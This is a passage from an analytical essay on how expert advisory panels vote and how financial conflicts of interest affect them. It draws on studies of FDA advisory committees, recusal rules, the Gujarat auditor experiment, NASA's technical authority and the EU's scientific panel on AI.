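Urfalino and Costa point out that the 2007 reform also ended spoken votes. A member who votes aloud can attach conditions to her answer, and somebody then has to decide how to count it. In 2006 a panel considered whether Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis, and the official count was seven yes, eight no and one abstention. Four of the seven had said yes only for the short period the trial covered. Another member asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no. If she had also made the other four choose, and they had chosen no, the count would have been 3 to 12.

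At the 2005 meeting on painkillers, the panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market. Four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four votes, the count would have been 13 for and 15 against. Urfalino and Costa examined 38 spoken votes, and this was the only one in which such conditions could have reversed the result, mostly because the other majorities were larger. But counting a conditional yes as a yes favours the developer when the panel is closely divided.

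After the switch, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, perhaps because members who would once have said yes with reservations had no other way to express their doubts. A graded ballot would let them record those doubts. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered asking FDA panels to vote on a scale, for example from one to nine, but found the idea "too novel and formalistic" and preferred votes that forced members to make up their minds.

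The wording of the question may also affect the result. In the *Management Science* study, the odds of a unanimous vote were about 2.5 times as high when the question was favourable to the product (has the developer demonstrated safety?) as when it was unfavourable (does the application raise safety concerns?). This estimate is uncertain.

### When members fear blame

Members of public panels also risk their reputations. After the blood pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out committee members by how they had voted. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) models a panel whose members all want the right decision but suffer an extra loss if they personally voted for a product that fails. As the panel grows, each vote becomes less likely to change the outcome. The risk of blame does not shrink in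 the same way, because a member who votes for release can be blamed whenever the panel releases a bad product, even if her vote was not needed.

The earlier example of a shared file that is right 80% of the time shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every member gains 1 when the panel releases a safe product and loses 1 when it releases an unsafe one, and members who voted for the unsafe release lose another 1 through blame. Without blame, a panel of nine under simple majority releases 97% of products with a favourable file. With blame, members sometimes vote against release despite a favourable reading, and the share falls to 62%. It is 32% for a panel of 31 and 6% for a panel of 99.

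Midjord and colleagues prove that when members all rely on the same file, which can be wrong, a large enough panel rejects almost everything, however small the blame for a bad release. A simple majority can still work well if members have independent evidence and the blame is not too large, because a large panel then hardly ever releases a bad product, so its members run little risk of being blamed.

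Requiring a unanimous vote for release can solve the problem if members first share what they know. A member can't vote against release and rely on her colleagues to pass the product, so she faces the same choice as if she were deciding alone. In the example, a member who knew that the file was favourable would expect to gain 0.8 from release and lose 0.4, so she would vote for it.

Members can also be blamed for opposing a good product. Midjord and colleagues (2015) added a loss for voting against a product that the panel releases and that turns out well. They found that the behaviour of very large panels depends on the ratio between the two kinds of blame. The published version, *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (2017), concludes that panels with imperfect shared evidence may accept or reject too often. The claim that large panels are too cautious therefore holds only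 if blame for releasing a bad product sufficiently outweighs blame for opposing a good one.

Evidence from FDA panels on the effect of panel size is mixed. In a simple regression on 174 meetings, Midjord and colleagues found that each additional member made a vote for approval about 1.3 percentage points less likely. Newham and Midjord used more votes and more controls and found no significant effect.

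### Whether public votes help against a lean

Fear of blame might seem a useful counterweight to a shared lean. Recall the member who gains 1 from any release and so needs only a 60% probability of safety, when the decision maker needs 80%. Let $K$ be the blame she expects for supporting a product that fails, and let $r$ be what the developer can make her lose for voting against release, such as a grant. If her vote decides the outcome, she votes for release when

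$$p+1+r>(4+K)(1-p).$$

With $K=5$ and $r=0$, her threshold rises to 80%, which is what the decision maker wants. If the developer can also impose a penalty of 1 on her for voting against release, the threshold falls to 70%. A penalty of 2 brings it back to 60%, the same as under a secret ballot that removed both pressures. With a larger penalty, public voting makes her lean toward release stronger than it would be under a secret ballot.

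If a member thinks the product will pass whatever she does, she expects her private gain either way, so it no longer affects her vote. Without pressure from the developer, even slight blame is then a reason to vote against release. Blame is therefore more likely to correct a lean toward release on a small panel, where members expect their votes to count, and to overcorrect it on a large one. Members are also blamed only if the harm comes to light and people trace it to the product. A member who expects to have retired by then has less to fear from blame than from losing next year's grant.

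Urfalino and Costa draw a similar distinction from Jeremy Bentham's 1791 writing on voting in assemblies. A secret ballot protects a researcher who fears that the developer will stop funding her trials. It doesn't change the incentive of a shareholder, who gains from release however she voted, and it hides any pattern in shareholders' votes from outsiders. The FDA's conflict rules at the time combined both kinds of interest into a single sum of money. Urfalino and Costa think that a researcher close enough to a company to depend on it has probably come to share its outlook anyway, which would favour public votes, but they acknowledge that they lack systematic data.

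Secrecy would also often fail, because a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to be able to attribute each opinion to the expert who holds it. Its present procedure hides the votes only until the count. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) calls this "secret-public" voting. The procedure protects members from one another's influence, but the developer and the press still learn how each member voted.

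*Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2015) proposes using an open and a secret vote together to get a second opinion from the same group. On a release panel, lower support in the secret vote than in the open one would suggest that members had felt pressure to approve, while higher support would suggest that they had feared blame for approving. The decision maker would need to keep the secret count from the developer, or members might worry that the developer could work out who had changed sides.

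### Whether panels should vote at all

Robert Califf wanted fewer votes when he was FDA commissioner. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, he proposed moving away from "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to a yes-or-no decision on a single question, and putting more emphasis on discussion. Like the 2010 change to device panels, this proposal has some merit when members lean towards release, because their votes reflect how much doubt they will accept as well as what they know. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), an analysis of FDA panel transcripts, finds that deliberation makes decisions significantly more accurate.

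But a discussion without a vote leaves the FDA free to decide what the panel meant. Lurie (2024), in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, argued that a vote holds the agency to account and makes the panel face the same choice as the agency. Lurie, a former FDA official who runs a consumer advocacy group, suspected that the agency wanted to avoid votes because overruling them causes controversy. Members can explain their votes, so the FDA can have both the count and the reasons. RAPS (2024) reported that some FDA officials defended votes at a conference in February 2024 and agreed that they make a panel's deliberations clearer.

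Panel members also want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes interviews with 30 current and former members in the first half of 2024, of whom 87% rated voting as very important, the highest of five grades. It also cites a survey of more than 400 members in which 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. These figures don't measure whether votes lead to better decisions. The Federation's *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* proposes requiring a vote whenever a panel reviews a product's safety and effectiveness.

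The 2007 switch provides another argument for keeping votes. If members ask more questions because they will soon have to vote without seeing their colleagues' answers, abolishing the vote could weaken the discussion that Califf wanted to emphasise. No one has tested this directly. GAO's 2026 report indicates that the FDA still holds some votes, but a larger change may be how seldom it asks for them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to an advisory committee, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021.

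## Evidence on whether financial ties change votes

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO, each covering a field such as heart drugs or vaccines. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, report that a committee had about ten standing members on average, who served four-year terms. Most members are scientists or doctors, but some represent consumers, patients or industry. The industry representatives cannot vote.

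The FDA adds temporary members to an advisory committee for a particular meeting that needs additional expertise. They made up half of the members at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

### How often the FDA follows a vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched 88% of the votes they could compare. By late 2022, it had approved 97% of the new drugs that got a yes vote and 33% of those that got a no vote. But the drugs approved after a no vote had waited a median of almost two years, and new evidence may have arrived by then. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs with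 a yes vote and had not approved 88% of those with a no vote.

Other studies found similar rates of agreement. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found 78% agreement from 2008 to 2015, and the study of temporary members found 85% from 2017 to 2021. As referrals fell, so did the number of drug committee meetings. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to the foundation Arnold Ventures, only 11 of the 55 new drugs the FDA approved in 2023 had gone to a committee.

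High agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions does not prove that the votes influence the agency. Daval and colleagues note that members may be predicting what the FDA would have done anyway, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants.

### Comparing members with and without ties

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, report that at the 2005 painkiller meeting, members who had consulted for the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the panel would have recommended withdrawing a second drug as well as Bextra.

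In a study from the consumer group Public Citizen, Lurie and colleagues analysed 76 meetings from 2001 to 2004 at which a drug committee voted yes or no on a particular product. Removing every member with a financial tie would not have changed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8.

That last comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. When a panel votes unanimously for a drug, removing any member shrinks the margin, even if that member has no ties to the developer. Ackerley and colleagues, working under contract to the FDA, repeated the analysis on 172 meetings up to early 2008, including 74 of the original 76. Removing members with ties to the developer made the margin less favourable at 49 meetings and more favourable at 19. When they excluded unanimous votes, those counts were 19 and 18.

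A better test compares panel members who heard the same presentations. Both teams calculated how likely members with ties were to vote for the product, relative to members without ties at the same meeting. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the developer | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
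| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The members who favoured the product more than their colleagues were those with ties to a competitor, who might have been expected to oppose it. The FDA took this as evidence that money does not bias votes. Lurie and colleagues suggest instead that a tie to any company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to industry in general. If so, these members still lean towards release, but because of their beliefs rather than any gain from this product. Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings for studying ties to the developer itself, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

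*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separates members with financial ties only to the developer from those who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the developer had 1.49 times the odds of voting for its product ($p=0.03$), which would raise a 50% chance of voting yes to 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board only for the developer, the odds ratio was 4.97 ($p=0.005$), which would raise a 50% chance to 83%.

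Members with ties to both the developer and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote yes than members without ties (1.16, $p=0.48$). In an interview with the medical news publisher Relias Media, Pham-Kanter suggested that these members depend less on any one firm, and may also be more expert or more sceptical.

The $p$-values imply wide margins of error, roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for members with ties on both sides and 1.6 to 15 for the advisory-board members. The first range includes 1.49, so the study does not establish that a tie to a competitor cancels a tie to the developer. The advisory-board result is stronger evidence of a lean toward the developer, but the lean's size and cause are very uncertain. A developer may invite people onto its board because they already believe in the drug. Making such a member resign from the board would not change her vote, although replacing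 her on the panel might change the vote count.

Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*, studied weaker ties that don't legally disqualify a member but could make them appear biased. At 86 meetings from 2008 to 2014, members with such ties voted with the majority 132 times out of 151. Without their votes, no result would have reversed and one would have become a tie. But voting with the majority is a poor test of bias, because if most of a panel shared a bias, its biased members would also vote with the majority.

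*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) finds that the direction of the effect depends on what counts as a tie. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval on the FDA's narrow measure, but significantly less likely on a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than either measure. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that links to advocacy groups also mattered more than financial ties.

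### Why the results differ

The effect of financial ties on votes is hard to measure partly because companies hire good experts. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, find that committee members with industry ties publish more and win more public research grants. Better judgement alone can make a member vote yes more often. Suppose 70% of the products that reach a panel are safe. An unbiased member who is right two-thirds of the time votes for release 57% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time does so 62% of the time. The odds ratio is about 1.25, even though neither member is biased. If only 30% of the products were safe, the better judge would vote yes less often than the other member, and industry ties would seem to make the better judge cautious.

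Kyle and Camara estimate members' skill and bias separately. In their model, members with financial ties tend to be more skilled and to vote for approval more often, but removing the ties would change the probability of a yes vote only slightly.

Another way to allow for skill is to compare votes with an outside standard. In *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks*, Golec and Cooper (2015) compared them with the FDA's final decisions and with share price reactions. Members with ties were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. Golec and Cooper read this as a sign of quality, but a captured member who voted yes to everything would do even better on this test, because they would never disagree with an approval. The FDA's decision also depends partly on the vote. When votes were compared with share price reactions, the two groups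 disagreed equally often. A Pfizer lawyer sat on the board that reviews the work of the institute that published their report.

The studies also cover only the ties that the FDA allowed, because recusal removes many of the members with the largest interests before the vote. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, ties to competitors outnumbered ties to developers by more than three to one, and 81% of the consulting ties to developers were worth $10,000 or less. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings barely moved the share prices of the companies affected, which suggests that a member with a small shareholding had little to gain from her vote. But share prices react only to news that investors didn't expect, so this may understate what release is worth to her. Either way, the votes of members with small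 ties are a poor guide to how someone would vote with half her income at stake.

In 2007, Congress passed a law that kept most members with financial ties off FDA advisory committees. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have predicted. But the FDA also switched to simultaneous voting that year, and the mix of drugs may have changed, so the finding is better evidence that excluding members with ties reduces expertise than that ties had been making panels stricter.

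### From one vote to the panel's result

A financial tie can change how a member votes without changing what the panel recommends. Pham-Kanter (who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter) has put the average effect of a tie to the developer at about ten percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, the average product meeting had 12.4 members, about 2.6 of whom had a tie to some company. Even if every one of those ties had the full ten-point effect, together they would add only about a quarter of a vote per meeting.

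A quarter of a vote matters only when the count is very close, and 46% of the votes in that data were unanimous. Removing every member with a financial tie would have changed 7 of 139 results. Four would have become tied votes, and two tied votes would have been broken, one in each direction. The only result that would have reversed was the vaccine committee's 9-to-6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. For that result to reverse, at least four of the nine members in the majority must have had financial ties. Most of these meetings took place before the switch to simultaneous voting. Unanimous votes became rarer after the switch, so financial ties could decide more results today.

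In 2021 a cancer panel reviewed six uses of three immunotherapies that had received accelerated approval. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that members with waivers voted to keep a use on the market more than three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for members without conflicts. That gap is close to Kanter's average. Excluding the members with waivers would have changed one of the six results, a much higher rate than 7 in 139, but six votes from a single review are too few to show that members with waivers change results more often on such panels.

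The panel's vote did not always determine the outcome either. Daval and colleagues report that the FDA's advisers voted to keep two uses of the immunotherapy atezolizumab, but the agency later asked the developer to withdraw them.

Removing tied members' votes from the count does not account for their influence on other members during discussion. If a member with a tie persuaded two colleagues to vote yes, those colleagues' votes still count after hers is removed. Lurie et al. and Ackerley et al. therefore also checked whether panels with a larger share of tied members were more favourable to the product. Neither team found a statistically significant relationship.

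### Interests that disclosure forms miss

The FDA's disclosure form mainly covers members' own finances. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the advocacy groups that these representatives belonged to. At 38% of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded that year. At 11% of the meetings, a representative's group received money from the developer of the drug under review. Representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting, and the section of the form that covers them, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of the page space. Kanter and Mankowitz did not examine how the representatives voted.

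The evidence is clearer for members of the public who speak at these meetings. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results on members' votes, but speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Some of this difference is due to selection, because developers have little reason to fly in critics. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a developer had flown a speaker to a meeting.

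Sometimes a whole panel shares an interest that would not count as a conflict on any disclosure form. By 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that could be misused, considered whether journals should publish the work. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, it voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

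Most of the board's members were scientists, whose careers depend on open publication. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, had also funded both studies. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the agency afterwards that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication.

The members' stake in open research cannot by itself explain the result, because they had the same stake in December, when they recommended withholding the details. The revised papers and new information about the viruses gave them other reasons to change their minds. A shared preference for publication may still have reduced how much new evidence they needed. The voting rule could also have mattered, since Fouchier's paper received 12 of 18 votes, exactly two thirds, and would have failed under a three-quarters rule. Recusal would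 have helped little, because most people who can judge a flu experiment have a stake in publishing such work.

### When every member has a tie

The FDA studies contain almost no panels on which everyone has a tie to the developer. Lurie and colleagues found that at 14% of meetings, at least three quarters of the standing members had some tie. But that figure counts ties to any company the meeting might affect, and it includes meetings on general topics, where ties were more common. Waivers have since become rare, and in fiscal year 2016 the FDA granted them to fewer than 1% of meeting participants.

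If every member of a panel has a financial tie, researchers cannot compare members with and without ties at the same meeting, and excluding everyone with a tie would leave no votes to count. The finding that ties rarely change a result does not apply to such a panel, because it depends on most members having no ties.

The estimates for individual members may carry over better. The nine-member example shows roughly what they would imply under a simple majority if a financial tie multiplied the odds of a yes vote by the same amount for safe and unsafe products.

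| Members with a tie | Odds ratio for a yes vote | Unsafe products released | Safe products held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Two of nine | 1.49 | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| All nine | 1.49 | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Two of nine | 4.97 | 29.3% | 7.0% |
| All nine | 4.97 | 91.6% | 0.1% |

With two tied members and the smaller odds ratio, a researcher would need very many meetings to detect the difference. If all nine members have the same modest bias, the panel releases more than twice as many unsafe products as an unbiased panel would.

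A lean of that size is easy to correct if the decision maker knows about it. Requiring six votes instead of five brings the error rates back to 13% and 17%. With the advisory-board odds ratio, she would need to require eight votes, and both error rates would still be about 20%. These figures assume that members don't change how they vote when the threshold rises, but members who want release may well do so.

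She would also have to know which odds ratio applies to her panel. The advisory-board estimate is very imprecise, and it comes from people whose ties the FDA had judged acceptable. A developer's own employees, or people with most of their savings in its shares, probably favor the developer more strongly.

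## Ways to make a panel independent of the developer

A decision maker who does not know how strongly her panel favors the developer can try to reduce the bias itself by changing who sits on the panel, who appoints and pays the members, or who has the job of looking for problems.

### Recusals and waivers

US law bars members of FDA committees from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. If FDA staff find a conflict on a member's disclosure form, they recuse her or seek a waiver. According to GAO, the agency can grant a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for her expertise outweighs the potential conflict. A separate authorisation covers members who might merely appear partial, for example because of a close relationship with someone at the developer.

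GAO's March 2026 audit covers the 17 meetings that the FDA's opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited members 496 times, and 15 of those invitations ended in recusal, by the member's choice or the agency's. The FDA also granted seven appearance authorisations and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who held shares in two competing firms, and the FDA noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

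A recusal rate of 3% could mean that few members had conflicts, that the FDA avoided inviting people who did, or that it judged conflicts leniently. Outsiders can't tell which, because the FDA does not publish how it judges them. It withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019, intending to update it. A 2012 law requires new guidance on members' financial interests, but as of March 2026 the FDA had neither issued the guidance nor set a date for it. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a date.

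The FDA must publish each waiver, with the reasons for it, at least 15 days before the meeting, but ethics rules generally prevent it from publishing appearance authorisations. So the public could learn about only one of the eight permissions the FDA gave for the opioid meetings.

The need for waivers varies between fields. From June 2018 to September 2024, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drug committee and none to members of nine other drug committees, perhaps because most leading cancer specialists have worked with a drug company.

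### What recusal costs

The nine-member example shows roughly how much expertise a panel can lose by becoming independent of the developer. Suppose three of the nine members have ties to the developer, and the decision maker thinks a false release is four times as bad as a false hold. The table compares keeping the three, recusing them and replacing them. It uses Pham-Kanter's odds ratios for members with ties only to the developer (1.49) and for members of its advisory board (4.97). As before, all members vote by their own signs and the decision maker picks the best bar for each panel.

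| The three members with ties | Best bar | Average loss per product |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, with no lean | 6 of 9 | 0.26 |
| Vote, with an odds ratio of 1.49 | 6 of 9 | 0.27 |
| Vote, with an odds ratio of 4.97 | 7 of 9 | 0.29 |
| Vote, and are captured | 7 or 8 of 9 | 0.36 |
| Recused, seats left empty | 4 or 5 of 6 | 0.36 |
| Replaced by people who are right 60% of the time | 6 of 9 | 0.32 |
| Replaced by people who are right 55% of the time | 6 of 9 | 0.36 |

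If the three have only the smaller lean, recusing them raises the average loss by a third. Even with the larger lean, the decision maker does better to keep them if she knows about it and requires seven votes. If she doesn't know about the lean and requires six votes, her loss is 0.41, or 0.69 if the three are captured. Recusal limits her loss to 0.36 however strongly the three lean, so it is most useful when she has little idea how strong the lean is.

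Replacing the three members helps only if their replacements are accurate enough. If the replacements are right only 55% of the time and all votes count equally, the panel does no better than it would with three empty seats. The fall in expertise that Cooper and Golec found after the 2007 law is therefore a serious drawback. That law also capped the number of waivers. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but no more than about 4% of meeting participants had waivers in any year from 2015 to 2024.

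The table leaves out public trust. A panel without conflicted members may be easier to defend after a mistake, even if it makes mistakes more often.

### Cooling-off periods and members who do not vote

A cooling-off period keeps people off a panel for a set time after they stop working for a developer. The FDA can take older ties into account, and its draft guidance describes cases in which a relationship more than a year old could still raise doubts about a member's impartiality. How much expertise members lose during a cooling-off period depends on how fast the field moves. A cardiologist who stopped consulting two years ago has probably lost little, while someone who left an AI company two years ago may know little about its current models. A cooling-off period also doesn't affect a member who hopes to join the developer later. Addressing that would require a ban on working for the developer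 after leaving the panel, which might discourage good candidates from serving.

A panel can also let conflicted experts speak without voting. The FDA's committees, for example, include non-voting industry representatives who are exempt from its conflict rules, although the FDA commissioner announced in April 2025 that the agency would remove these representatives where the law allows. The FDA also invites guest speakers, who do not need a formal waiver to present if they acknowledge their conflicts at the meeting. At the 17 opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies.

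This arrangement lets the panel use the expert's knowledge without giving her a vote, but she can still influence the other members. It works best when they can check what she tells them. A chair could also ask her to leave before the panel deliberates, so that she answers questions but does not help weigh the two errors.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

The best evidence on appointment and pay comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The researchers left about half of 473 plants under the usual rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central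 fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

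The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central pay would achieve alone. Repeating the measurements may have been essential, and it would be the hardest part for a release panel to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney within weeks, but the harm from a painkiller may take years to appear. A regulator could partly make up for this by sending a random sample of cases to a second panel and comparing the results. The Gujarat auditors also reported measurements, some of them plainly false, whereas panel members give opinions, and the auditors studied by Moore and colleagues seem to have believed their own slanted opinions. Central pay should still reduce such a bias if it comes from working for the client, but the size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to how much.

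If a central body appoints panel members and pays them from a fund, the members depend on whoever controls that fund. A regulator that wants a product released can choose sympathetic experts as easily as a developer can.

### Choosing members with the right specialty bias

Whoever appoints the panel must also decide which kinds of specialists to include. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) studies experts who each judge one aspect of a proposal and give that aspect too much weight, which it calls specialty bias. On the painkiller panel, a cardiologist with this bias would be too keen on release when the heart data are good and too reluctant when they are bad. A lean towards release would instead make her more likely to vote for release whatever the data show.

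The experts in the model also share a lean toward change, because they ignore a loss that change imposes on the decision maker. She therefore wants stronger evidence for change than they do. She cannot remove this difference, but she can choose experts whose specialty bias limits the harm it does.

For example, nine members each privately score one aspect of a product between −1 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The decision maker wants release only if the average score is above 0.2. A member with a specialty bias of 0 wants release whenever the average is above 0, and a member with a bias of 1 cares only about her own score. Solving the model for this case gives the bias the decision maker would prefer under each voting rule.

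| Votes required | Best specialty bias |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Makes no difference |
| 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.31 |

The reason is again what a member can infer from being pivotal. If release requires only two votes, a pivotal member knows that seven of her eight colleagues voted against it. If she cares about the aspects they assess, she demands a better score on her own, which suits the cautious decision maker. If release requires six votes, a pivotal member knows that five colleagues voted for it, so the same member would lower her standard. The decision maker then prefers specialists who ignore their colleagues. If release requires eight or nine votes, the colleagues' support is such strong evidence that the decision maker also wants members to relax their standards somewhat, so a moderate bias is best.

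Members who know nothing about the product can also be useful in this model. They vote in whatever way leaves the decision to the informed members, who then vote on their own evidence. Name Correa and Yildirim show that including uninformed members can help the decision maker under a rule such as unanimity if she cannot find experts with the right bias. In 2018, they had concluded that enlarging a committee can help deter capture even when the new members are uninformed.

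These results are hard to apply because nobody can reliably measure specialty bias before appointing someone. But they suggest that broad-minded generalists are not always the best choice. Under a two-thirds rule (six votes in the example), generalists are the members most likely to convince themselves to ignore their own doubts.

### Paying someone to argue against release

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) makes a case for using partisan people instead of the impartial ones that the designs so far try to find. The decision maker cannot observe how much effort people put into looking for evidence, and the paper argues that she can often get a more thorough search by paying two people, one to argue for each side.

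Suppose a decision-maker wants one search for evidence of benefit and another for evidence of harm. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only the search for benefit succeeds, she releases the product, and if only the search for harm succeeds, she refuses it. If both succeed or both fail, she orders limited testing. She can base the pay for the searches only on her final decision.

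If one investigator does both searches, the decision maker has to pay her only when the decision is to release or refuse. If she were also paid when the decision is to test, she could collect her fee without searching. A single search leads to a release or a refusal 40% of the time. A second search raises this only to 48%, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other when she finds both. The fee must be 12.5 to make the extra 8 percentage points worth the effort of the second search. Her average pay is then 6, for work that costs her 2.

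Each side can have its own advocate, who is paid a fee only when her side wins. An advocate wins 24% of the time if both advocates search, and never if she doesn't search. A fee of about 4.2 is enough to persuade her to search, and the two advocates together cost 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee of this kind would persuade a single investigator to do both searches.

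Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. This does less harm when the other advocate can find the same evidence independently, but the developer often controls access to it. The developer is already a well-paid advocate for release, so a release panel should also hear from someone who is paid to argue against release and has access to the same data. The panel's members could still be biased, but they would have seen the best case against release before voting.

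### A technical authority outside the project

An organisation can also separate the people who judge safety from those responsible for schedule and cost. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

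The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set technical requirements and decide on every exemption from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or cost. Its engineers would still work for NASA, but a project manager could not cut their budget because they raised a problem. Boeing employees who approve items on behalf of the aviation regulator lack that protection when Boeing sets their salaries. An independent authority would require a second team of skilled engineers, who may know less about the daily work than the people inside the project.

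NASA set up technical authorities after the *Columbia* accident, and its next hard case was Boeing's Starliner capsule. In June 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and several thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely. NASA officials decided unanimously to return it without the crew, and it landed safely that September.

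The cautious side won, but dissenting was difficult. NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, found failures of leadership and culture as well as hardware. Some interviewees said managers dismissed views that did not fit the outcome the managers wanted, and some had stopped speaking up. The investigation also found that NASA's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions. NASA, the decision maker, shared that interest with the developer, and a rule about members' shares or consulting fees would not have addressed it. A separate budget protects engineers who object, but it does not ensure that managers listen to them.

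### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The European Union has a panel of 60 experts to advise on its AI Act, including on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars members from being employed by any AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. Members must also declare any other interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the European Commission publishes the declarations.

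This ban is stricter than the FDA's system because it has no waiver for a provider's employee with rare expertise. It is looser because it covers only jobs and contracts during the term, with no cooling-off period, and members' shareholdings are left to their declarations of interest. For example, Miles Brundage, one of the 60 members, worked at OpenAI until 2024. According to the European Commission, most members work in universities, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

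Nationality rules further limit the choice of experts. At least four fifths of members must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Economic Area, and no more than three can come from any one of these countries. The limit of three spreads influence between countries, but it may exclude a fourth excellent candidate from France or Germany.

The panel's strongest formal power is to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a possible risk, which requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and decides whether to act or close it, so the vote is advisory in the terms used here. The panel does not vote on releases.

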